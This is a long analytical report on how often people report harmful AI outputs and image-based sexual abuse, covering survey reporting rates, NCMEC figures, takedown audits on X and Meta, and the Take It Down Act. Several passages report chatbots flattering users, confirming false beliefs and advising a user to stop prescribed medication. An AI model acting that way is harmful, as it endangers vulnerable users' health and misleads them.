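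Ninety-three complaints is very few for a service that had about 700 million weekly users, although many people would complain to OpenAI first, or to nobody. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The company calls the estimate uncertain, and some of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT. But if the chatbot made matters worse for only one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people in one week.

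Users may be most satisfied where the risk of disempowerment is greatest. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research in which software judged from users' messages whether a conversation was going well. Self-expression did best, with seven good conversations for every bad one, and multimedia and technical help did worst. In Anthropic's data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, against less than 1% for software development. The two studies cover different chatbots and their categories don't match exactly, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

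A company that uses complaints to decide what to change could make its product worse. Suppose that in one week a chatbot wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless requests and confirms 10,000 users' false beliefs. If 1 in 100 of the refused users complains but only 1 in 5,000 of the others does, the company receives 100 complaints about refusals and two about false beliefs. If the company then loosens its rules, wrongful refusals might halve while confirmed false beliefs double. Total complaints would fall from 102 to 54, and the company could wrongly conclude that the change had improved the product.

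### When users and relatives do speak up

The GPT-4o update is also the best evidence that users can expose a failure quickly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how users complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025, monitored user feedback among other signals, changed the system prompt late on 27 April and started restoring the old version the next day.

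That failure was unusually easy to spot. Everyone got the new version within two days, could compare its answers with the previous week's, and could post examples for others to recognise. Comparing and sharing answers is likely to reveal sudden faults that affect many people at once. It is much less likely to reveal a false belief that grows over months in one person's conversations, or a wrong dose or security hole that nobody has noticed.

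Relatives and friends report some of the cases that users don't. They make up much of the Human Line, the support group behind the 185 accounts. The group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). One of its founders got involved after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was involuntarily hospitalized for three weeks. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a case in which a relative reported that a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia had stopped her medication after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness.

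Relatives notice changes in behaviour. In the second-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, 84% described isolation and 48% a broken relationship. Milder harm gives relatives little to notice, and they may be unable to point to a particular output because they can't see the conversation. Some users have nobody close enough to notice anything. Among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter came from people whose other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Chance also plays a part. In 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, a man became worried about a friend only after the friend asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project and the code turned out to make no sense.

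Relatives who notice a harmful output may not know where to report it. In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. She had not complained to OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for the company.

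## How often people report abuse they know about

The mother in Utah complained about ChatGPT to a consumer agency, not to OpenAI, which could have changed the chatbot's behaviour. If a survey had asked whether she told anyone, she would have said yes, but that would not have shown how likely OpenAI was to find out. A reporting rate, the share of people aware of an abuse who report it, therefore needs to specify who receives the report. The same victims can tell friends, platforms and the police at different rates.

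### Platforms, police and confidants

The closest evidence on AI-made images comes from *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in autumn 2024. Of the 82 who said that someone had used technology to make nude images of them, 35% had reported the perpetrator to an app or platform where that person shared the images, and 21% had gone to the police. Blocking was more common, at 48%, but a block only stops the perpetrator from contacting the victim and doesn't send the image to the platform for review.

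Thorn also found that 84% of the victims sought some form of support. That figure includes people who only blocked the perpetrator or told a friend, and it is more than twice the share who reported to a platform.

With only 82 victims, sampling error alone means the share who report to a platform could be between about 25% and 45%, and the share who report to the police between about 12% and 30%. Respondents under 18 also needed a caregiver's consent, which may have excluded some who find it hardest to talk to adults. The survey asked about reports to platforms where the perpetrator had shared the images, but it did not measure reports to the company whose software made them.

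People who haven't been through this expect to do much more about it than victims do. Among Thorn's respondents who knew of no such images, 57% said they would report the person to the platform, 53% that they would go to the police, and 62% that they would tell a parent or another trusted relative. Only 34% of victims had told a relative. These are different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone failed to do what they had expected to do, but a company that asks its users whether they would use a report button should expect inflated answers.

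For police reports, the longest record is the US government's National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of households about crimes whether or not the police know of them. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of 23.6% of rapes and sexual assaults in 2024, compared with 46.0% in 2023. Victims are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in a year. Half of the households answered a redesigned questionnaire in 2024, which left a smaller sample for the old one, and the rate for robbery rose from 42% to 73%. A range of a quarter to a half is probably safer than either year's figure. These figures also include reports by witnesses, relatives and school officials, so the share of victims who went to the police themselves must be lower.

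The reporting rate also depends on how many incidents a survey uncovers. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives an estimate of about 911,000 rapes and sexual assaults for 2024, based on the redesigned questionnaire. The old questionnaire produced an estimate of about 561,000 for the same year. If the police had learned of none of the additional incidents, the 2024 reporting rate would be about 15% instead of 24%. The police probably did learn of some, so 15% is an extreme case, but better questions can lower a reporting rate even when victims' behavior hasn't changed. The preliminary figures for 2025 don't include a police reporting rate, and the final ones are due in 2027.

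Surveys about the abuse of children often ask only whether the victim told anyone. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, surveyed 6,204 Americans aged 18 to 28 about what had happened to them before they turned 18. In 60.8% of the 4,149 incidents for which respondents answered the question, they had told nobody. The researchers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and sought out people with such experiences, so the sample doesn't represent all young Americans. The definition of abuse is also broad. It includes threats, altered pictures, and sexual images that a teenager willingly sent to someone at least five years older, and some respondents may not have thought of the last of these as abuse at the time.

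Smaller studies of child sexual abuse in general, most of it presumably offline, show that what victims disclose rarely reaches an authority. In *Disclosure pathways and correlates of child sexual abuse among secondary school adolescents*, based on one Nigerian city, 28 of 75 victims had told someone, usually their mother or a friend, and only two had told a teacher or an authority. *Unveiling Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in China* examines 353 cases that people described online, of which only 52 had been disclosed before and four had reached the police. The Chinese figures overstate silence, because people who have already told their story may have less reason to post it on a forum. *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* uses a much better sample, from nationally representative surveys of 11,912 children in 12 countries. It also found that children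 who told anyone about online abuse relied mainly on friends, not on the police or helplines.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* found that 30.9% of adult victims in its ten-country survey had not told anyone about the abuse or reported it. Victims answered about their most significant experience, which people are probably more likely to mention than a minor one. Estimates vary widely, and two earlier studies that the paper cites found that 43.9% and 73% of victims had confided in no one.

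The newest figures come from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 American minors in late 2025. Among those who had experienced an online sexual interaction, such as a request for nude photographs, one in five had told nobody. Some 87% had used online tools to block or report, but this figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many reported to the platform.

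| Experience and population | Year of survey | Recipient | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake nudes, ages 13–20, US (82 victims) | 2024 | Platform where the images were | 35% | Thorn |
| Same victims | 2024 | Police | 21% | Thorn |
| Same victims | 2024 | School authorities | 23% | Thorn |
| Same victims | 2024 | Parent or trusted relative | 34% | Thorn |
| Rape and sexual assault, age 12 and over, US | 2023 | Police | 46.0% | Tapp and Coen |
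| Rape and sexual assault, age 12 and over, US | 2024 | Police | 23.6% | Tapp and Coen |
| Image-based abuse before age 18, US (4,149 incidents) | 2023–24 | Anyone at all | 39.2% | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Image-based abuse, adults in 10 countries | 2023 | Anyone at all | At most 69.1% | *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* |
| Online sexual interaction, ages 9–17, US | 2025 | Anyone at all | About 80% | Thorn |
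| Child sexual abuse, one Nigerian city (75 victims) | – | Anyone at all | 37.3% | *Disclosure pathways and correlates of child sexual abuse among secondary school adolescents* |
| Same victims | – | Teacher or authority | 2.7% | *Disclosure pathways and correlates of child sexual abuse among secondary school adolescents* |

The rows for "anyone at all" don't measure how often people report to a company. A girl who tells only her best friend counts as a yes in those rows, even though nobody at the platform finds out. The crime survey and Mitchell and colleagues also count incidents, while the others count people. Someone who reports one incident out of five counts as a reporter when a survey counts people, but only one of their five incidents counts as reported when it counts incidents.

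People report some crimes readily. The crime survey found that the police learned of 75% of car thefts in 2024. Owners presumably need a police report to claim on their insurance, and they have little reason to feel ashamed.

### Why people stay silent

Mitchell and colleagues asked the young adults why they had told nobody, and let them choose several reasons for each incident. The most common reason, given for 53.9% of undisclosed incidents, was fear of getting into trouble with their family. In 41.9% they feared losing their phone or other technology, and in 20.1% they feared trouble with the police. Many of these incidents involved pictures the teenagers had taken of themselves, often under pressure, so they could expect adults to ask why.

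The classmate in the earlier example took no such picture, so might find it easier to tell an adult. Thorn's deepfake survey offers some support for this. In that survey, 76% of teenage victims of deepfake nudes sought help offline, compared with 46% of teenagers in an earlier Thorn survey who had faced other online sexual interactions. Thorn warns that the two surveys are not directly comparable, and the 76% figure comes from only 45 teenagers.

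Embarrassment was a reason for staying silent in 52.9% of the undisclosed incidents, and people can feel it even when they have done nothing wrong. A fake can be as humiliating as a real photograph if people believe it. One 15-year-old girl told Thorn that the people depicted "have no way to prove" that an image isn't real. To report the image, the victim also has to show it to another stranger. Some victims blame themselves, and other people often blame them too. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 22% of minors blamed the victim when someone's nudes leaked, and fear of shame and judgement had grown as a reason for keeping quiet.

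Fear of the perpetrator is harder to quantify. Almost half of the perpetrators in the ten-country survey of adults were current or former partners, and 23.6% of female victims named a current partner. If a woman's boyfriend is the only other person who has the image, he will know from a removal notice who complained. In the Nigerian study, 42% of those who had told nobody described explicit threats, though that figure comes from interviews with very few people. Tapp and Coen mention that people may also avoid going to the police because they don't want to get the offender into trouble. A girl might well hesitate to have a classmate arrested, for example.

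Victims may also think a report will achieve nothing. In 38.7% of the undisclosed incidents in Mitchell and colleagues' survey, respondents hadn't believed that anyone could help. People who had been victimised in other ways as children were more likely to feel this way, perhaps because they had asked for help before and not got it. Pessimism about platforms has some basis. *Mapping the Burden*, by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, reports that 95% of the people the British charity Refuge interviewed were dissatisfied with platforms' responses.

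Other people would report if they knew where. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* cites an earlier study in which only a third of victims felt confident that they knew where or how to get support. In the 12-country surveys, children who knew where to seek help after a sexual assault were more likely to tell someone about online abuse. Knowing where to go may have encouraged them, or supportive families may have both taught them where to seek help and made them more willing to talk. When an image is made with AI, it is harder to work out where to report it. The Tennessee plaintiff had at least four places to choose from, and she would have needed to know how the image was made to think of reporting it to the provider.

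Some people don't report abuse because they see no need to. Respondents considered 36.9% of the undisclosed incidents no big deal, and in 45.2% they thought they could handle it themselves. In the ten-country survey, 61.4% of victims said they had suffered at least one harm, and the rest reported none. Men were more likely than women to say that they were fine with what had happened, or even found it funny or flattering. A company therefore shouldn't expect every victim to report, even with a perfect form. But a girl who shrugs off an image may not know that the same perpetrator is making pictures of 18 others, who could have been helped by her report.

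Companies can address some of these reasons by putting the form where people will find it, accepting complaints from people without an account and telling complainants what happened. They can't do much about a 14-year-old's fear that her parents will take away her phone. All the percentages from Mitchell and colleagues cover people who told nobody, so they exclude someone who confided in a friend but never contacted the platform. Her reasons could be quite different. She has already overcome some of her embarrassment, so perhaps she doubted that the platform would act, or her friend talked her out of reporting.

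### What the CyberTipline's totals count

The CyberTipline receives many reports, but its counts are not a substitute for surveys. In 2025 it received 170,193 reports from the public and 21,181,300 from companies, according to NCMEC, so the public sent about 0.8% of the total. Just over 5,700 reports came directly from victims, more than twice as many as in 2024 but only about one in every 3,700 reports.

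Nobody knows how many members of the public came across abuse and didn't report it, so that 0.8% is not a reporting rate. American law requires companies to report suspected child abuse material once they become aware of it, and many use software that finds known images automatically. A single company can send more reports in a month than the public does in a year. Five companies accounted for over three quarters of all company reports.

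The totals may also understate users' contribution. If a girl flags an image on a social network and the network passes it on to NCMEC, the CyberTipline counts a company report, although the company might never have noticed the image without her. If, purely for illustration, 5% of company reports began this way, users would have prompted more than a million of them, six times as many as the public sent directly. The totals don't separate reports that began with a user from those that began with software, so the 0.8% is best read as only the public's direct share.

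Victims seem more willing to ask for removal than to report a crime. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a free and anonymous service for people who think that sexual images of them as children may be online. It shares a digital fingerprint of each image with participating platforms, which can look for copies. In 2025 people made more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos, about 23 times the number of victims' reports to the CyberTipline. One person may make several requests, and some come from outside the United States, so the ratio of victims is uncertain, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many victims who won't file a report will use an anonymous service.

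The number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Reports of child sex trafficking more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, which NCMEC attributes at least partly to a new law that requires companies to report it. NCMEC says the data now give a more realistic picture, which means that earlier totals were too low. Duplicates also inflate the numbers. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over the years.

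Report counts are even harder to interpret for AI. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, AI-related reports rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold increase. But 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training models. Those reports contained no information police could use to find an offender or a victim, and an image in a training set does not show that a model has generated anything. Without Amazon's reports, the increase is roughly sixfold, and part of that could reflect better detection.

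About 182,000 of the remaining reports involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. In about 145,000 of these, a user had applied AI to an existing abuse file without a text prompt. Another 133,000 reports were connected to AI in some way, but lacked enough detail to determine how.

The counts can also be too low. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labelled just over 11,000 of the images and videos they submitted as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. A provider that searches thoroughly for abuse will also send more reports than one that barely looks, so ranking companies by number of reports could easily make the most careful ones look the worst.

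### What rate to assume for AI outputs

Nobody appears to have measured directly how often people who recognise a harmful AI output report it to the company that could act. Researchers would need to find people who saw such an output and didn't report it. A provider's complaint records include only people who reported. Its other records may show what the model produced, but not whether the user recognised the harm or whether an image reached the person it depicts. Surveys can find people who remember an incident and didn't report it, but most can't verify what the output was or who received any complaint. An experiment could measure the rate by showing people harmful outputs and counting the reports, but researchers can't ethically circulate fake nudes of real people.

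A planner has to estimate reporting rates from the most similar cases available. The following ranges are judgements based on those cases, and they apply only to people who know about the output and recognise that it is harmful.

| Situation | Recipient | Range to plan with | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depicted person knows of a sexual image | Host platform | 10–45% | 35% of 82 young victims |
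| Depicted person knows of a sexual image | Police | 10–30% | 21% of the same victims |
| User notices a bad answer in a private chat | Provider | Below 10% | Ratings by Google's developers |

The upper end of the range for platforms comes from the sampling error in Thorn's survey. The lower end is much lower because the survey covers only young Americans, many of whom had a parent or school to help them. The survey also counts victims as having reported if they reported the perpetrator once, though someone with 50 images on four platforms may not have reported them all. Only 11% of victims aged 18 to 20 had gone to the police, compared with 30% of younger victims. This is weak evidence that adults are less likely to report, because the older group had only 37 people.

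The estimate for private chats comes from the Google programmers in the previous section, who rated about 0.6% of the coding assistant's turns, although software detected annoyance in about 7%. Even if every rating had been a complaint about an annoying answer, they would have complained about only 9% of such answers. A dangerous answer might provoke more people to act than bad code does, but there is no evidence that it does, and a planner who assumes a higher rate should have to provide some. There is even less evidence about bystanders, such as a boy who sees a fake picture of a classmate in a group chat, or about someone who learns that a chatbot has called him a criminal.

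These rates are higher than many people might expect, but user reporting still fails as a backstop. In the earlier example, 480 of 10,000 harmful outputs reached someone who would object, and 384 of those people recognised the harm. If the company again acts on 60% of reports, it would act on about 23 outputs at a 10% reporting rate, 81 at 35%, and 104 at 45%. Even if all 384 people reported the harm, the company would act on only about 230 of the 10,000 outputs.

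## What happens after a report is filed

The examples so far have assumed that a company acts on 60% of valid reports. On X in 2024, the actual share seems to have depended almost entirely on which form the complainant used. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nude images there and reported half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, while the other 25 were still up three weeks after being reported.

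### Two ways to report the same picture

The researchers generated pictures of five women who don't exist and used face-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that they resembled no real person. Ten new accounts each posted one picture of each woman. Other accounts in the women's names then reported the pictures through two forms, with messages as similar as the forms allowed. One message began "I own the copyright to this photo" and the other began "This is a photo of me".

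| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Accounts that posted the images | All five temporarily suspended | No penalty and no notice |
| Extra information X required | Street address, link to the original | Official ID |

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to remove material promptly after a valid copyright notice. A platform that ignores the notice can become liable for the infringement. X's rule against non-consensual nudity was only company policy, and another US law, Section 230, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. X therefore risked very little in 2024 by ignoring a complaint about nudity. The audit can't prove that this was the reason, since X may have had more staff or better software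 for copyright, but the threat of liability would also explain why a company pays for those.

The test was small, and the reports may not have been independent. In the copyright group, X removed all the images of each woman within minutes of each other, which suggests that it handled them in batches. If the 25 nudity reports were independent, zero removals would rule out a true removal rate above about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. If X made only five decisions, one per woman, the result would rule out only rates above about 45%. The difference between the forms would still be statistically significant, because five removals out of five against none out of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

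Other limits are harder to quantify. An invented woman has no genuine ID, so X may have had a reason to set the nudity reports aside that wouldn't apply to a real complainant. The images came from new accounts and averaged about eight views each, so a system that ranks reports by reach would have put them near the bottom. The study covered only one platform and took place before the law on intimate images changed.

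A copyright complaint is also a poor substitute for a working nudity form. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a girl whose classmate altered her yearbook picture may have no claim. X sends the complaint, including the complainant's name and address, to the person who posted the image, so a woman hiding from a former partner can't safely file one.

### Fitting the abuse into a form

Real complaints are more complicated than the ones in the audit. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people in the United States who had tried to get intimate images of themselves taken down. Someone had stolen one participant's erotic photos, impersonated the participant on Instagram and solicited sex from their followers. Instagram wouldn't let the participant select impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content together, so they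 searched the web to find out which was most likely to get a response.

Steps people took to protect themselves could make reporting impossible. One woman had repeatedly blocked and unblocked the man threatening her, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. She had also deleted his Discord messages because they were hard to look at, so she no longer had the evidence Discord needed. Another person no longer had copies of their stolen photos and had to take screenshots of the abusive site before they could ask Google to remove the links. They filled in Google's form four to six times because the site kept putting the pictures back.

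Newer forms are somewhat better but still inconsistent. Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. All seven now have at least one route for people without an account. Reddit lists non-consensual intimate media as a main category, but Facebook and Instagram put it under bullying or adult content. Snapchat's option is for someone whose nudes have leaked, which doesn't describe a girl who never took any. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat each have more than one route and don't explain whether one leads to a faster review.

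### Sorting and review

A report's category affects whether a person ever looks at it and which rule that person applies. An Instagram case shows how both can go wrong. It is the subject of *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its rulings on content. In September 2025 someone posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of hers told the Board that the video was AI-made and that the woman hadn't consented to it.

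Meta had several chances to examine the video. Its software flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but didn't prioritise it for human review. Two users reported it a few days later, and their reports weren't prioritised either. One of them appealed to Meta, again got no review, and then appealed to the Board. Meta's specialists looked at the video only after the Board raised the case. They decided that it broke no rule and restricted it to adults. The Board ordered its removal on 23 June 2026, about nine months after it appeared.

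Meta removes an image as non-consensual only if there is some sign that the person in it didn't consent. A report from that person counts as a sign, but a report from a friend doesn't, because Meta says it can't check whether the friend speaks for that person. The woman had closed her account. Meta told the Board that it had no indication she was "a real person" but would have removed the video if she had reported it herself.

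In *Comment on Meta's Oversight Board on Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation*, Skeadas, Amos and colleagues put most of the blame on how reports are sorted, pointing out that no user's report reached human review. They write for the Integrity Institute, whose members have built moderation systems at large platforms. They argue that software can't determine whether someone consented, so a person should see every complaint of this kind, ideally within hours.

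Their account differs from the Board's on an important point. They state that users reported the video as AI-made impersonation, but the Board's decision records that users reported it for pornography, and mentions the impersonation claim only in connection with the later appeal to the Board. If the Board is right, Meta's software received a pornography complaint about a video of a woman who was mostly dressed, so the complaint's low ranking isn't surprising. More reviewers might not have helped, since Meta's specialists also cleared the video once they saw it. The reviewers needed a rule that let them take the friend's word seriously.

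The Board recommended three changes: treating AI-made sexualised impersonation as a sign of missing consent, letting users name trusted people who can report for them, and adding a separate reporting category available worldwide. At the time, Meta's special form for intimate images was open only to residents of Texas and Florida. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated in September, Meta rejects the first change as not "operationally feasible" because some people willingly share AI images of themselves. Meta is still assessing the other two and worries that people would falsely claim to speak for someone else.

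A complaint can also end without anyone making a decision. In *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* (2024), the Oversight Board expressed concern that Meta automatically closed appeals about image-based sexual abuse, although the Board didn't know how widely Meta did this. The Board chooses its cases, so they can't show how common such failures are. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the charity Refuge in which more than half of those who had reported intimate image abuse got no response, and 41% had reported content more than three times to get one.

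Of the 13 cases described in the interviews, three were finished within a day. All three involved people who were minors at the time, which gives platforms stronger reasons to act. Seven cases took months or years, two people were still reporting when they were interviewed, and one case has no recorded duration. These figures measure how long people had to keep reporting, not how long it took to remove every copy. Severe cases are probably over-represented because the researchers sought out people with a lot of reporting experience.

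Some decisions left the complainant little better off. Instagram eventually disabled the impersonation account mentioned earlier, but only for three days. The woman who had trouble reporting on Reddit had already reported a man on Discord for offering to pay her for sexual images while she was a minor. Moderators there banned her for several days, citing "teen self-endangerment." When she later complained to Reddit, she left out parts of what had happened because she feared another ban. Platforms responded better to lawyers, but few interviewees had one.

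Reported content usually stays up during review. According to Harlan and colleagues, TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to others, so that person might reasonably conclude that it is gone. The other five platforms don't explain what happens during review. Skeadas and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the platform stops recommending a reported post and blocks resharing until someone has reviewed it. An innocent poster would lose some reach for a few hours, which seems a small enough loss to accept.

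### What the Take It Down Act requires

Since 19 May 2026, complaints about intimate images in the United States have had legal force similar to copyright complaints. The Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service, requires platforms to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces the act, it covers social media, messaging and image-sharing services, and applies to both real and AI-made images. A violation can cost a platform $53,088.

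According to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a valid request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. The depicted person can also authorise someone else to file the request. In the United States, the friend in the Instagram case could therefore have filed one for the woman if she had agreed and the video was explicit enough for the law to apply.

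The Oversight Board's June decision mentions similar limits in other countries, 48 hours in Britain and 24 hours in India. Images can spread widely in 48 hours, but X left the images in the audit up for three weeks, so any enforceable limit is an improvement.

It is less clear how well platforms comply. Indicator, a news site, looked for reporting routes at 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, and found one that could cover AI-made intimate images at every service except Apple. Some were hard to find or required an account. Indicator didn't test whether a report gets an image removed. X already had a form in 2024, so we would learn far more from repeating the earlier audit under the new law than from counting forms again.

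The FTC (2026) sent its first warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. The agency found that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a complaint site if a platform hasn't met their request after 48 hours. The FTC also monitors platforms itself, but its enforcement through complaints depends on users filing a second report when the first one fails, so the complaints don't include anyone who gave up after the first.

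Even perfect compliance would have a limited effect on coverage. In the earlier example, with a reporting rate of 35%, a company that acted on 60% of reports dealt with 81 of the 10,000 harmful outputs. If the law made it act on every report, it would deal with 134. That matters a great deal to the 53 additional people, but the other 9,866 outputs are never reported, so the law would not affect them.

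The law also has gaps. Harlan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what duties AI companies have if they build tools for making such images but don't host what users produce. The letters to the nudify companies suggest that the FTC takes a broad view of who counts as a platform. But if an app shows each picture only to the customer who requested it, a removal process won't help a woman who doesn't know the picture exists, and it won't stop the app from making another. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent but, unlike the laws of Britain, South Korea and Australia, not to create them.

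The law doesn't cover non-intimate fakes or false statements in text. Someone who wants such a post removed has to rely on platform rules, which may protect someone else. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a deepfake of a local politician that Meta had left on Facebook. The Board ordered its removal because it contained hate speech against refugees. A fake that falsely attributed a harmless opinion about parking to her wouldn't have broken that rule, even if many voters had believed it.

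### The risk of false complaints

A law that makes platforms remove images quickly also makes it easier to remove images that should stay up. According to Harlan and colleagues, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, warns that the Take It Down Act has no safeguards against false complaints. It also warns that people whose lawful images are removed in good faith may have no recourse against the platform. The law doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal either.

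Platforms have a financial incentive to remove images even when a request is doubtful. If a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is valid and that ignoring it will lead to a fine, the expected cost of leaving the image up is about $531. That is far more than the platform is likely to earn from one post, while removing the image costs it almost nothing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about malicious complaints against trans people and sex workers, and about political speech.

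The X audit offers some evidence for this concern. X took down 25 images and suspended five accounts after the researchers filed copyright complaints as women who didn't exist, using randomly generated addresses. X did make some checks, as it had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter complaint earlier. But it accepted a longer statement, which someone determined to lie could also write.

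Harlan and colleagues nevertheless want platforms to remove an image as soon as someone attests that it shows them without their consent, and to check afterwards. They argue that leaving a real victim's image online does much more harm than wrongly hiding a lawful one for a while. That seems right for most private individuals, provided a wrongful removal is temporary. This requires someone to read appeals promptly, and the 2024 concerns about Meta's automatically closed appeals are a reason not to assume that will happen.

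### Copies and new versions

A successful report may remove only one post. In a test before the main audit, X took down an image after a copyright complaint but left an identical copy online, even when the same account had posted both. Platforms can find copies by hash matching, and the Take It Down Act now requires them to remove the ones they know about.

The software reduces a picture to a short string of bits, called a fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abusive images. The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms tend to use perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits, and a platform treats two pictures as the same if at most 30 bits differ. A resized copy might differ in 5 bits and be blocked, while a heavily cropped one might differ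 in 60 and get through. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, because each bit has an even chance of matching. The platform could raise the limit to catch the cropped copy, but raising it too far would block innocent pictures.

StopNCII works like NCMEC's Take It Down service but is for adults. A woman can submit a fingerprint of an intimate picture before it has spread, which can save her from reporting every copy separately. Most of the seven platforms in the walkthrough take part, but the scheme is voluntary, and the forums and private chats where many fakes circulate are unlikely to join. She also needs a copy of the image, which a woman who has only heard about a deepfake doesn't have.

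AI weakens the method further because nobody has to reuse an old picture. If the boy in the earlier example learns that the school has had his image of a classmate removed, he can generate another in a different pose. The new image shows the same girl, but its fingerprint may be no closer to the first image's than an unrelated photograph's would be. The law's reference to identical copies doesn't cover the new image either. If he makes 50 versions and posts each once, somebody has to find and report all 50.

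Matching faces instead of pictures would catch many of these versions. Skeadas and colleagues suggest that people could voluntarily register their faces so that a platform can flag unauthorised uses. The Oversight Board considered and rejected the idea because of the risks of surveillance and bias. YouTube's likeness detection already does something similar for people who enrol.

### Why removal rarely corrects the model

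Even if the platform deletes every copy within a day, the model can still produce a new image. The duties the FTC describes concern the image, so a host platform can comply fully without telling the model's provider. The provider then learns nothing about the account that made the image or the safeguard that failed to stop it.

The host platform often can't tell the provider about a report, because it doesn't know which provider to contact, or even that the image is AI-made. The Instagram video carried no AI label. Meta was not yet detecting the relevant metadata in videos on a large scale, and the video's poster hadn't disclosed that it was AI-made. The CyberTipline figures suggest that this is common, since NCMEC's staff identified about 14 AI-generated files for every one that companies labelled. Even a label may not name the model, which an engineer needs to know to fix anything.

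The depicted person can try to complain to the provider herself, but usually through a separate procedure. Google's form for Gemini images doesn't cover removal, so she has to report the picture again to each site that hosts it. To use the form, she has to work out that Gemini made the picture and keep a copy she probably wants to delete.

A provider that receives a report about a generated image has to trace the image to an account. It also needs to know what the user typed or uploaded before it can correct the model or its filters, because the image alone may not reveal how the user got past the safeguards. Many image models, however, are files that anyone can download, alter and run on their own computer, and Skeadas and colleagues note that users can strip out the safeguards completely. The developer of such a model can fix the next version, but it can't change copies that people have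 already downloaded.

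## How delay reduces what a report can prevent

The complaint about the Instagram video worked, but only about nine months after someone posted it. By then, most of the people who would ever see the video had probably seen it. Removal prevents only later views, so how much a successful report prevents depends on the reporting delay, the time from when a model generates the content until the platform removes it. Outsiders rarely know when a model made an image, so most of the figures below start from posting instead.

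### Where the time goes

Suppose the boy in the earlier example posts his picture on Monday morning. His classmate hears about it on Tuesday morning, but she is afraid of what her parents will say and doesn't report it until Thursday morning. The platform reviews her report and deletes the post on Saturday morning. The following week, a friend finds a copy on another account. The delay consists of discovery, the decision to report, review, removal and the search for copies. The original post was up for 120 hours, only 48 of them after the platform received the report.

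Legal deadlines, whether fixed or flexible, don't cover the time content circulates before anyone reports it to the platform. The Take It Down Act's 48 hours run from a valid request, so the platform in this example has obeyed the law. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, make the same point about Europe, where Germany and Austria used to give platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires them to act "expeditiously".

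Finding another copy of the picture can start the process again. Suppose the platform's software misses a new copy every week for ten weeks, and the platform removes each one within 48 hours of a report. The platform meets every deadline, but the picture still circulates for more than two months.

### A half-life model

The effect of delay is easiest to estimate by assuming that attention to a post halves at regular intervals. If it halves every h hours, then removal after T hours prevents this share of the post's total views:

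share of views prevented = 2^(−T/h)

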